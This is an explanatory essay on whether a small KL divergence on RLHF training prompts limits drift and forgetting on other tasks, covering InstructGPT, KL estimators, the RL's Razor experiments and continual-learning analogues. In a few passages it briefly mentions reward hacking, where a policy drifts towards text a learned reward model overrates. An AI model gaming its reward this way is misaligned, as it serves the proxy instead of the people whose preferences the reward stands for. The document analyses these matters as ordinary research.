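# Why a small KL divergence on RLHF training prompts does not bound drift on other tasks

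## The KL penalty in RLHF and the prompts it is computed on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, after its initial training on large amounts of text, so that its answers come closer to what people prefer. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and researchers call such a model a policy. RLHF raises the probability of responses that people would rate highly. Developers usually also add a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, a frozen copy of the model usually made just before the reinforcement learning. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is measured here in nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits) and equals zero only when the two distributions are equal.

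Developers compute the KL divergence only on the prompts they train on, but people then use the model for programming, mathematics, other languages and requests that nobody anticipated. A small KL divergence at the end of training therefore does not guarantee that the model has hardly changed in those uses. Some researchers nevertheless report that this KL divergence predicts quite well how much of its earlier skill a model loses, so researchers disagree about how much the missing guarantee matters in practice.

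### The objective

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that popularised RLHF for language models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. First, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contractors wrote good responses to a set of prompts and the model learned to reproduce them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the responses they preferred. Finally, in the reinforcement learning step, the SFT model wrote responses to a further set of prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) changed the SFT model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

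No person checks the responses in that last step, and the policy can move towards text that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues gave this as their reason for adding the KL penalty, and did not present it as a way to protect skills on unrelated tasks. Later researchers have given the penalty a broader purpose. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), for example, includes catastrophic forgetting among the problems that the penalty should mitigate.

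Training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $D$ is the distribution of training prompts, and $y$ is a response. $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ given $x$ under the policy being trained, $\pi_0$ is the reference policy, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The inner average is over responses sampled from the policy, and the outer one is over training prompts. The coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence.

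For a single prompt the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

| Response | Reference | Policy | Log-ratio | Policy × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.251 | +0.226 |
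| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.099 | −0.110 |

The last column adds up to about 0.116 nats.

This quantity is called reverse KL because the sum weights each response by its probability under the trained policy. Forward KL weights by the reference policy instead, and for the same prompt it is 0.7 log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.1), or about 0.154. The gap between the two can be much wider. If training drives the probability of B to zero, forward KL is infinite, while reverse KL is log(1/0.7), only 0.357 nats. So even on a prompt in the training set, the usual penalty stays modest and finite when the policy completely loses a response that the reference policy gave three times in ten. As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the penalty is large in the opposite case, when the new policy puts substantial probability on responses that were unlikely under the reference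 model.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

Summing over every response that a language model could write is out of the question, and Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, call the exact value intractable. Developers sample instead. The policy writes a response made of $T$ tokens (words or fragments of words), both models assign a probability to each token given the ones before it, and the estimate is the sum of the log-ratios:

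$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

The reverse KL is the average of this sum over many responses from the policy. The sum for a single response can be negative, even though the divergence never is. In the example, a sample of A gives +0.251 and a sample of B gives −1.099, because B is less likely under the policy than under the reference. Four samples that happen to contain one B average −0.086. The noise is largest relative to the divergence when the two models are close. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared two nearly identical normal distributions with a true divergence of 0.005 and found that the plain log-ratio had a standard deviation twenty times the value it estimated.

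Schulman's remedy, known as k3, adds a term that averages to zero. With $\rho=\pi_0/\pi$, the estimate becomes $\rho-1-\log\rho$, which cannot be negative. In the example it is 0.029 on A and 0.901 on B, and the average is again 0.116. In his test, k3 cut the standard deviation to about 1.4 times the true KL. The estimate still depends on rare responses, since B appears in one sample out of ten but supplies more than three quarters of the k3 total. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) addresses the same problem at the scale of real models, where the log-ratio can become very large on rare samples.

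The choice of estimator can also change which divergence training penalizes. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt, puts the k3 estimator directly in the training loss. The Mila-led team showed that this produces the gradient of the forward KL at each token, although the stated objective uses the reverse KL.

Published KL figures are hard to compare because some are per token and others are per response. If the log-ratio averages 0.01 nats per token over a 500-token response, the total is 5 nats, and both numbers correctly describe the run. The per-token average also doesn't show where the change occurs. All 5 nats might come from one token, such as the one that determines whether an answer begins with help or a refusal.

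### Prompts outside the average

In practice $D$ is a finite list of $N$ prompts, and the penalty is $\beta$ times $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(x_i)$, where $\mathrm{KL}(x_i)$ is the divergence on prompt $i$. A prompt $x'$ that is not on the list adds no term to this sum, however much the policy changes on it. Suppose the list holds only the prompt from the table, and the policy's probabilities on $x'$ have gone from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.01 and 0.99. The divergence on $x'$ is 1.14 nats, about ten times that on the listed prompt, but the average over the training list is still 0.116 nats.

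Training does change the responses to $x'$, because the same weights produce the responses to every prompt. An update that improves a bedtime story also changes, by some amount, the weights that produce a Python function. The gradient of the penalty contains only terms from the training prompts, so the penalty limits a change on $x'$ only to the extent that the same change in the weights would also alter the responses to those prompts. That extent may be large or small, and it cannot be determined from the KL value.

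The KL penalty constrains rare prompts little more than prompts missing from training. If $x'$ appears once in a list of a thousand prompts, its KL of 1.14 nats adds about 0.001 to the average, which is well within the sampling noise. How large the KL can be on another set of prompts, given the training average, depends on the density ratio, which is how much more common each prompt is in that set than in training.

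InstructGPT's training prompts are an example of such a list. The model is old, but Ouyang and colleagues documented its prompts in unusual detail. The reinforcement-learning step used 31,144 prompts, all typed by customers into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models. Training ran for 256,000 episodes (one prompt and one response each), so each prompt came up about eight times. A language classifier labelled around 96% of the full dataset as English, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the true share was 99% or more because the classifier made mistakes. The full dataset also included prompts in at least twenty other languages. If the reinforcement-learning prompts had the same mix, somewhere between 300 and 1,250 of them were not in English.

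The prompts also covered a narrow range of uses. Contractors sorted the reward-model prompts into ten categories, and Ouyang and colleagues report a similar distribution for the reinforcement-learning prompts. Generation made up 45.6%, open question answering 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2% and chat 8.4%. None of the ten categories was code, mathematics or translation. The paper's illustrative prompts include a question about which programming language a snippet of Java is in and a request for the derivative of the sine function, but Ouyang and colleagues describe instructions about code or in other languages as very rare in their fine-tuning data. The KL divergence they penalised was therefore averaged mostly over English requests to write something.

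Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02, which constrains the policy only loosely. Lambert shows that, for one prompt in isolation, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. At this optimum, a reward gap of 0.027 between responses A and B is enough to move their probabilities from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.1. In InstructGPT's reward model, the gap is the log-odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other, so 0.027 means that labellers prefer A in only 50.7% of comparisons. Actual training stops far short of this optimum, so a small KL value may be due as much to the length of training and the step size as to the penalty. Scores on several public benchmarks still fell, which led Ouyang and colleagues to mix ordinary next-word training on pretraining text into the updates, a variant they called PPO-ptx.

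### The penalty in 2026

Use of the penalty now depends mainly on where the reward comes from, and it remains standard when the reward comes from a learned model. Lambert's textbook describes KL to a reference policy as the regulariser in most RLHF implementations as of 2026, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses it as the baseline in its summarisation experiments. In those experiments, replacing the reference at intervals does better than keeping it fixed with a shrinking $\beta$. After each replacement, KL is measured from the new reference, so the policy may be much further from the original model than a small KL value suggests.

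Developers often leave the penalty out when a program can check the answer, with a unit test or a known numerical result. In *Q&A 3* of the course that goes with his book, Lambert agrees with the usual explanation that such a checker is not a learned proxy for human judgement, so there is much less to over-optimise. In *Lecture 10*, he names GLM-5 and the Kimi models among the recent recipes without the penalty. He also took part in TMax, which trained agents to work in a computer terminal. There a small KL penalty made collapses in training less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set $\beta$ to zero.

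Practice varies, however. DeepSeek-R1's published objective kept a KL term, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026), a June paper on models trained with checkable rewards, still describes the penalty as a common addition. The Mila-led team also found that a KL term stabilized otherwise unstable training when responses came from out-of-date copies of the policy, as happens in large asynchronous runs, provided the estimator was in the right place.

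Developers can also log the KL divergence without penalising it. Lambert shows a run on the open model OLMo-2-7B with $\beta$ set to zero, in which the KL rose and then fluctuated over about a million episodes while the reward climbed. In the first RLHF paper on language models, the researchers instead chose a target KL, and a controller raised or lowered $\beta$ by at most 2% at a time to reach it. A small KL in the OLMo run would have been a finding about the model, whereas a small KL under the controller mostly reflects the chosen target. In both cases, the KL is averaged over training prompts.

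### Drift and forgetting, bounds and predictors

Here, drift means any change in the policy's output distribution on some prompt, and forgetting means a measured fall in performance on a task that the model could do before training. KL divergence measures the size of drift, but not whether performance improved or worsened. In the worked example, the divergence is 0.116 nats in each of the following cases. If A is the correct answer, the policy's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%; if B is correct, it fell from 30% to 10%; if A and B are two wordings of the same answer, it did not change.

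The size of the drift also does not determine how much performance is lost. Suppose the reference policy gives a correct answer probability 0.51 and a wrong one 0.49, and training swaps the two probabilities. The KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats, but on a benchmark that always takes the model's most probable answer, as Ouyang and colleagues' automatic evaluations did, the model now gets that question wrong. A policy can also rewrite every solution in a new style, with a divergence of many nats, and still solve the same problems.

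The other distinction is between treating the KL divergence as a bound and treating it as a predictor. A bound holds in every case. For example, a divergence of zero on a prompt guarantees identical output distributions on that prompt, for any model and any training method. A predictor is right on average in the cases that someone has tested, as when the fine-tuned models with larger divergences in an experiment also lost more of their old skills. One counterexample disproves a bound, and the prompt $x'$ above is a counterexample to any claim that the training average limits drift elsewhere. It barely weakens a predictor, since the arithmetic does not show how often real training produces a prompt like $x'$. But a close correlation across fifty trained models does not guarantee that the fifty-first will fit the pattern, particularly if its developers chose different prompts or a different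 training method.

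## The view that a small divergence on training prompts predicts little forgetting

The most developed case for the KL divergence as a predictor comes from a group at MIT. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned models on one new task at a time, measured how far each model had moved on that task, and then tested what it had lost elsewhere. They report that one number accurately predicts the loss on earlier tasks, and they call this an empirical forgetting law. The number is

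$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $\tau$ is the distribution of prompts in the new task and $\pi_0$ is the model before fine-tuning. This is forward KL, not the reverse KL of the usual RLHF penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues also use the divergence mainly as a measurement. They set $\beta$ to zero in their language-model runs, so a penalty cannot explain why the divergence stayed small in some of them.

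Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) later published the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations with the same abstract. They write there that the divergence determines how much a model forgets, which is a stronger claim than their fits support. They do not claim a bound, and proving one would require further conditions. According to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), a penalty on the current task's inputs prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old.

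### Why measure only the new task

Earlier researchers had proposed that forgetting depends on how much a model's outputs change on its past tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues object that nobody can measure this for a large language model, because its past tasks are too numerous to list and may be unlimited. Wolfe also points out in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* that people who fine-tune a model rarely have its original training text.

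Developers always have the prompts of the new task, though. If the divergence on those prompts tracks forgetting, they can log it during training and stop or change a run before any benchmark score drops. This is the view's main practical appeal, and it would also apply to RLHF, where many developers already log a KL value.

### The language-model runs

Shenfeld and colleagues trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained each copy on mathematics questions, chemistry questions, or a tool-use task in which the model must choose the right software call. For each task, they trained some copies with SFT and others with GRPO, on the same prompts. The GRPO reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

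SFT needs full solutions, but the mathematics dataset contained only final answers. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore sampled up to sixteen solutions per question from DeepSeek-R1 and kept one that reached the right answer, which gave them solutions for 96% of the questions. They did the same for chemistry with GPT-4o. The SFT copies therefore learned to imitate a different model, while the GRPO copies learned from their own attempts.

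Settings such as the learning rate affect both how much a model learns and how much it forgets, so a single run of each method would have been weak evidence. The team trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. The sweep was wider for SFT, with eighty possible combinations of the listed settings, compared with ten for GRPO.

They measured forgetting on six benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks:

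| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation of a passage |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects |
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check |
| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions |

Only HumanEval tests code, and all six are in English, so these runs contain no evidence about other languages.

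The GRPO models improved on the new task while their scores on the old benchmarks barely changed. The SFT models also improved, but their scores on the old benchmarks fell substantially. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop elsewhere. In chemistry and tool use, the SFT models kept some of the old skill at modest accuracy on the new task but lost it quickly as that accuracy rose.

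Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the same contrast outside language. They trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. They also repeated the SFT runs on chemistry with Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started from higher scores but, like the smallest, reached high accuracy only by losing old skills.

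Benchmark scores can fall for superficial reasons, such as a change in how a model formats its answers, so the team compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the training tasks. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, the GRPO model scored 0.94 against the original and the SFT model 0.56, although both had reached similar accuracy on the new task. This part of the study comes closest to directly measuring change on other prompts, but it compares the models' internal activations, not their output distributions.

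### The ParityMNIST experiment

These runs show that GRPO forgets less than SFT, but not why. To find out, Shenfeld and colleagues needed to repeat the fine-tuning hundreds of times. This would take too much compute with a language model, so they built a small version of the problem using images.

MNIST is a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST is a similar dataset of clothing images. In ParityMNIST, the network sees a digit and must answer with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. Many different output distributions are therefore perfectly accurate, much as many different texts can solve the same mathematics problem.

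The team trained a small three-layer network on 500 images from each collection. Each digit's label was chosen at random from the five digits of the same parity, so the network learned to spread its probability across all five. An extra input indicated which collection an image came from. Then they fine-tuned the network on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on FashionMNIST.

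They fine-tuned in five ways. One was GRPO with a reward for correct parity, and another was GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.1. The other three were SFT with different labels. In the first, they labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. In the second, they labeled even digits 0 or 4 at random and odd digits 1 or 5. In the third, they used KL-minimal labels, which Shenfeld and colleagues call the oracle. They drew each image's label from the distribution closest to the original network's output among all those with perfect parity.

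A worked example shows how much the labels matter. Suppose that the original network, given a picture of a 4, puts probability 0.18 on each even digit and 0.02 on each odd one. The KL-minimal distribution discards the odd digits and scales the rest up to 0.2 each. If each version of SFT reproduces its labels exactly, the divergences are:

| Labels for even digits | Policy after training | Reverse KL (nats) |
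|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | All probability on 0 | 1.71 |
| 0 or 4 at random | 0.5 on 0 and 0.5 on 4 | 1.02 |
| KL-minimal | 0.2 on each even digit | 0.11 |

All three policies get parity right every time, but the first has moved about sixteen times as far as the last. The table uses reverse KL because all three policies give odd digits zero probability, which would make forward KL infinite. Real training never quite reduces those probabilities to zero, so the forward KL in the experiment was finite.

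Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate, its schedule and the number of passes through the data, which gave sixty runs per method. They also recorded checkpoints during training, for about 500 results per method. GRPO again led to slower forgetting than SFT, and the two arbitrary sets of SFT labels led to different trade-offs between parity accuracy and forgetting. But when the team plotted forgetting against forward KL on the digits, the results from GRPO and both sets of labels fell on the same curve.

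SFT on the KL-minimal labels kept more of the FashionMNIST skill than GRPO did and had the best trade-off of any method. SFT on labels produced by a GRPO-trained network matched that network's trade-off. Both results support the idea that forgetting depends on the distribution a model ends up with and not on the training algorithm. If GRPO's advantage came from reinforcement learning itself, SFT should have done worse than GRPO whatever labels it used.

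### How good the predictor is

Shenfeld and colleagues then compared forward KL with other measures of change by fitting forgetting on FashionMNIST as a quadratic function of each measure. The $R^2$ of each fit is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | $R^2$ on ParityMNIST |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute change in probabilities) | 0.80 |
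| Output distribution, L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, L1 | 0.34 |
| Activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activations, L1 | 0.52 |

Reverse KL comes close behind forward KL, so the choice between them matters little here.

Surprisingly, the Fisher-weighted measure predicted forgetting worse than a measure that used only the new task, even though it drew on the old one. The Fisher information matrix describes how fast a model's output distribution changes, on given inputs, as its weights move in each direction, and the team computed it on inputs from the previous task. It approximates the KL divergence only for small weight changes, though, and some of these runs may have moved too far for that. The team also had the FashionMNIST images but did not measure the KL divergence on them, which would have been the most obvious comparison.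 They took all their distributional measures on the digits, so the table cannot show how much accuracy a developer loses by measuring the wrong inputs.

They also considered the sparsity of the weight changes, since earlier work had suggested that reinforcement learning changes few weights and SFT changes many. They traced this difference to bfloat16, a low-precision number format that rounds away very small updates. In full precision, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

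The $R^2$ of 0.96 is for the small image network trained on ParityMNIST. For the language models, the same kind of fit between forward KL and forgetting gave an $R^2$ of 0.71. The typical error of that fit is more than half the spread in forgetting between models, compared with about a fifth for the image network. The ParityMNIST figure is probably also higher because many of the 500 points are checkpoints from the same few dozen runs, all of which start at zero divergence and zero forgetting.

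Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise, since they could only estimate KL and accuracy for the language models, and they note that the errors average to zero. But the errors of any ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term average to zero, so this doesn't distinguish noise from a cause of forgetting that KL misses. Noise in the estimates is a reasonable guess and may account for much of the weaker fit.

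Short accounts of the work tend to leave out the distinction. Shenfeld and colleagues call the divergence an "excellent predictor" on the project page but give neither figure. Wolfe's overview explains the ParityMNIST search clearly but also omits the fits. A reader who sees only the 0.96 elsewhere could easily mistake it for a result about language models.

### Why reinforcement learning moves less

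If a small divergence goes with little forgetting, explaining GRPO's advantage over SFT means explaining why it diverges less. GRPO differs from SFT by learning from the model's own responses (on-policy training) and by pushing probability away from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these differences on the chemistry task by adding two methods. A simple form of REINFORCE samples from the current model and learns only from the correct answers, while SimPO learns from fixed correct and incorrect answers that other models wrote. REINFORCE behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and REINFORCE, reached the same accuracy as the others with a much smaller divergence, so sampling from the model itself seems to be what keeps the divergence small.

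They also offer a theorem, which starts from a single prompt with a finite set of possible responses. Let $S$ be the correct ones and $p$ the current policy. Sampling from $p$ and throwing away every wrong response leaves the distribution $p(\cdot\mid S)$, which keeps the relative probabilities of the correct responses. For any other distribution $q$ that produces only correct responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log p(S).$$

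The last term does not depend on $q$, so the divergence is smallest when $q$ equals $p(\cdot\mid S)$. In the example above, the original network puts probability 0.9 on the even digits, so the minimum is $-\log 0.9$, or 0.11 nats, as in the last row of the table.

Policy gradient methods, including GRPO, approach this target in steps. When the reward is 0 or 1, each update moves the policy towards its own responses that earned a 1, as closely as the model can represent them. According to the theorem, repeating this update leads to the perfect policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting point, among all policies the model can represent. SFT does not have this tendency, because its labels may come from anywhere.

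The result depends on strong assumptions. The reward must be binary, which excludes the graded scores of an RLHF reward model. The set of policies must be convex in a suitable sense, and the proof uses an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters up to a normalising constant. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally satisfy this, and that training may then miss the minimum. The proof also assumes that every policy in the family gives every response some probability and that one of them is perfect. Both cannot hold if any response is wrong, so the result is best read as describing a policy that approaches perfection without reaching it.

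More important for forgetting, the theorem covers only the trained task. It includes no second prompt, so it implies nothing about FashionMNIST or HumanEval. It gives a reason to expect GRPO to end with a small divergence on its training prompts, but only the experiments support the further claim that old skills are preserved.

### Mechanism and scale

Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task should disrupt older knowledge, though they mention interference between representations and limits on capacity as possibilities. Their best clue comes from ParityMNIST, where they compared the weight update at each training step with the direction that would most increase the error on FashionMNIST. Steps that changed the digit outputs more also tended to point further in the harmful direction. This shows the pattern step by step but does not explain it. Rojas Nunez,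 Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, have since looked for an explanation in the model's attention heads. In their experiment, reinforcement learning preserved more old skill than SFT despite a larger KL divergence.

They also concede that nobody knows whether the relationship holds at frontier scale or across more varied text. Their language-model comparison of GRPO and SFT used a 3-billion-parameter model, and only the SFT runs went up to 14 billion. They did not study reinforcement learning from out-of-date samples, which is common in large training runs.

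Each run in *RL's Razor* also had one narrow task and a reward that a program could check, whereas Ouyang and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of mixed requests against a learned reward. A broader set of training prompts might make the divergence a better guide to other skills, since more of those skills would resemble something in training. But it might also hide a large change on a few prompts inside a small average. *RL's Razor* does not test either possibility.

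The view has nevertheless started to shape new training methods. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) propose a method meant to keep the advantages of on-policy training when no reward is available. They show a copy of the model a worked demonstration for each prompt, then train the model, without the demonstration, to match that copy on the model's own responses. On the tool-use task with Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct, the copy that saw demonstrations was 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the demonstrations with SFT. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues treat that closeness as a reason to expect less forgetting, and models trained with their method forgot substantially less than those trained with SFT.

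Tests by other groups have given weaker support. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, and *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found some negative correlations, though from very small samples.

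## The opposing views: the penalty protects only its own prompts, or is not what protects skills

The weaker results from other groups allow two objections to relying on the KL value. The first is that a penalty protects only the inputs on which developers compute it, so old skills can still degrade on other inputs. The second is that the penalty matters little on any input, because reinforcement learning preserves old skills by training on the model's own responses. We call these the coverage view and the on-policy view, and we call the position of Shenfeld and colleagues the predictor view.

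### Holding old outputs fixed on new inputs

The coverage view comes from continual learning, which studies how to teach a network new tasks without ruining its performance on old ones. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) trains image classifiers on a new task using only that task's images, for cases where the original training images are no longer available, perhaps because they are proprietary or too bulky to reuse.

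Before training, they run the original network on every new image and record the probabilities it gives to the old labels. A network that learned to name a thousand kinds of object will spread its probability over those thousand labels even when the picture shows a bird from a different dataset. Li and Hoiem then add output units for the new labels, train those units alone, and finally train the whole network to minimise

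$$\lambda_o\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+\mathcal{R}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new labels and $\mathcal{R}$ is a standard penalty on large weights. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}$ is the cross-entropy between the recorded probabilities for the old labels and the current ones, and $\lambda_o$, usually 1, sets its strength. Taking square roots and rescaling first softens both sets of probabilities, which turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25 and gives unlikely labels more weight.

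Cross-entropy equals forward KL plus the entropy of the recorded probabilities, which training cannot change. The method therefore penalises forward KL from the old network, averaged over the new task's images.

If the network's old-label outputs stayed the same on every relevant image, its accuracy on the old task could not change. Training uses the new images in place of the relevant ones, and Li and Hoiem acknowledge that the new images may be a poor sample of the old domain. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021) gives the usual reason for accepting this, which is that keeping old data is undesirable and does not scale.

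### When the old and new tasks differ

Li and Hoiem tested the substitution on pairs of tasks with varying degrees of similarity. They compared their method with plain fine-tuning, which ignores the old task, and with joint training, which uses both the old and new images and labels. The table shows how many accuracy points AlexNet, an early image network, lost on its old task.

| Old task, then new task | Fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Joint training |
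|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects, then everyday objects | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet objects, then indoor scenes | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet objects, then bird species | 6.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Places365 scenes, then bird species | 8.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet objects, then handwritten digits | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

The method lost less than fine-tuning in every row, so the coverage view must allow that a penalty on new inputs helps. Its protection was weakest for the digits, which Li and Hoiem had expected because images of digits are poor indirect supervision for a task about photographs. Joint training shows that the network could learn digits with almost no loss of its old skill, so the 7.3-point loss was avoidable. With scenes and birds, joint training also lost 1.5 points, so part of the method's loss there reflects a real conflict over the shared weights.

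Joint training had the old labels as well as the old images, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the images. Still, the gap could be large even for a less extreme pair of tasks. When Li and Hoiem used VGG, a larger network, to repeat the step from ImageNet to birds, their method lost 8.2 points and joint training lost 0.2.

*An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) says that Li and Hoiem's method, Learning without Forgetting, can help when the old and new tasks are similar. The developers of A-LTM, a nearly identical method from the same time, concluded that keeping the old data was necessary. They had started with small datasets and moved to large ones, whereas Li and Hoiem started with a well-trained network and added smaller tasks. RLHF is closer to Li and Hoiem's setup, which is a point in favour of its penalty.

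Forgetting doesn't always increase with the distance between tasks. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), the second task mixed the first task's data with a dissimilar task in varying proportions, and forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity. Tasks that a network represents very differently may interfere little with each other. A KL penalty could therefore do little to protect a skill far from the prompts it covers, but that skill may also be unlikely to degrade.

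Replay methods keep some old data rather than relying on new data alone. Rebuffi and colleagues (2017) and Castro and colleagues (2018) stored a small set of examples from old image classes and trained the model to preserve its old outputs on both those examples and new images. If a penalty protects only the inputs it is applied to, this is the right remedy, though someone must decide which old inputs matter.

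### The RLHF penalty has the same form

Leaving out the softening step, the two penalties are

$$\lambda_o\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\big],$$

with Li and Hoiem's on the left and the RLHF penalty on the right. In both, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the earlier model and $D$ contains only the inputs of the current training. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, also liken the KL penalty to Li and Hoiem's method.

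The direction of the divergence differs, but this may not matter much, because Li and Hoiem found that other ways of comparing old and new outputs worked about as well.

More importantly, Li and Hoiem's network has separate output units for old and new labels, so it can learn the new labels while its old-label probabilities stay fixed. A language model has a single distribution over responses, which the reward and the penalty push in opposite directions. Raising $\beta$ therefore directly reduces reward on the same prompts, which limits how far a developer can raise it. Even in Li and Hoiem's setting, too large a $\lambda_o$ sometimes hurt performance on both tasks.

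If the method's weakness comes from its inputs, RLHF should share it. A KL penalty on requests for English prose would then protect French translation or programming only to the extent that they depend on the same parts of the network. We can't infer that extent from the analogy, because language tasks share grammar, vocabulary and much else, and may have more in common than photographs and digits do.

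Ouyang and colleagues did add old data to InstructGPT's training. Their PPO-ptx objective is the penalised reward plus

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big],$$

where $x$ is now a passage of pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this term. Maximising it is equivalent to minimising the forward KL from the distribution of that text to the policy. It is replay in the ordinary sense, since it ties the policy to the old data and not to the reference policy's outputs.

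Ouyang and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty did not repair the falls in benchmark scores, and concluded that the pretraining data distribution was critical for maintaining the model's capabilities. This fits well with the view that the penalty protects only its own prompts, but they did not give the limited range of prompts as the reason. The amount of pretraining text also mattered. With four times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement-learning episodes, the policy's loss on pretraining text often rose during training. They settled on eight times as many, which doubled the training time.

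### Training on the model's own responses

In *Retaining by Doing*, Howard Chen and three colleagues at Princeton argue that GRPO limits forgetting because it trains on the model's own responses. If they are right, searching for better prompts to penalise addresses the wrong cause. They list three differences between GRPO and SFT: GRPO trains on responses from the current model, it usually includes a KL penalty, and it weights each response by an advantage, meaning its reward compared with the other responses to the same prompt. When they remove the penalty and the advantage in turn, forgetting stays low in most of their runs.

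This conclusion runs against the textbook expectation that reinforcement learning should forget more than SFT. SFT minimises forward KL from the target distribution to the policy, which is expected to spread probability over everything in the target. Penalised reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL from the policy to its optimum, which is expected to concentrate probability on one part of the target and abandon the rest.

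The Princeton team examined the puzzle with a simulation on a number line, where the target has one hump for old knowledge and one for the new task. They stopped training when the policy's overlap with the new hump had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and measured how much overlap it had lost with the old one.

If the policy is a single bell curve, the textbook expectation holds, with forward KL losing 0.64 and reverse KL losing 0.70. If the policy starts with two humps, forward KL loses 0.12, while reverse KL leaves the old hump largely intact. Forward KL first stretches the second hump towards the new data and then takes probability from the old hump, whereas reverse KL moves the second hump to the new data. The team argues that real language models are closer to the two-hump case.

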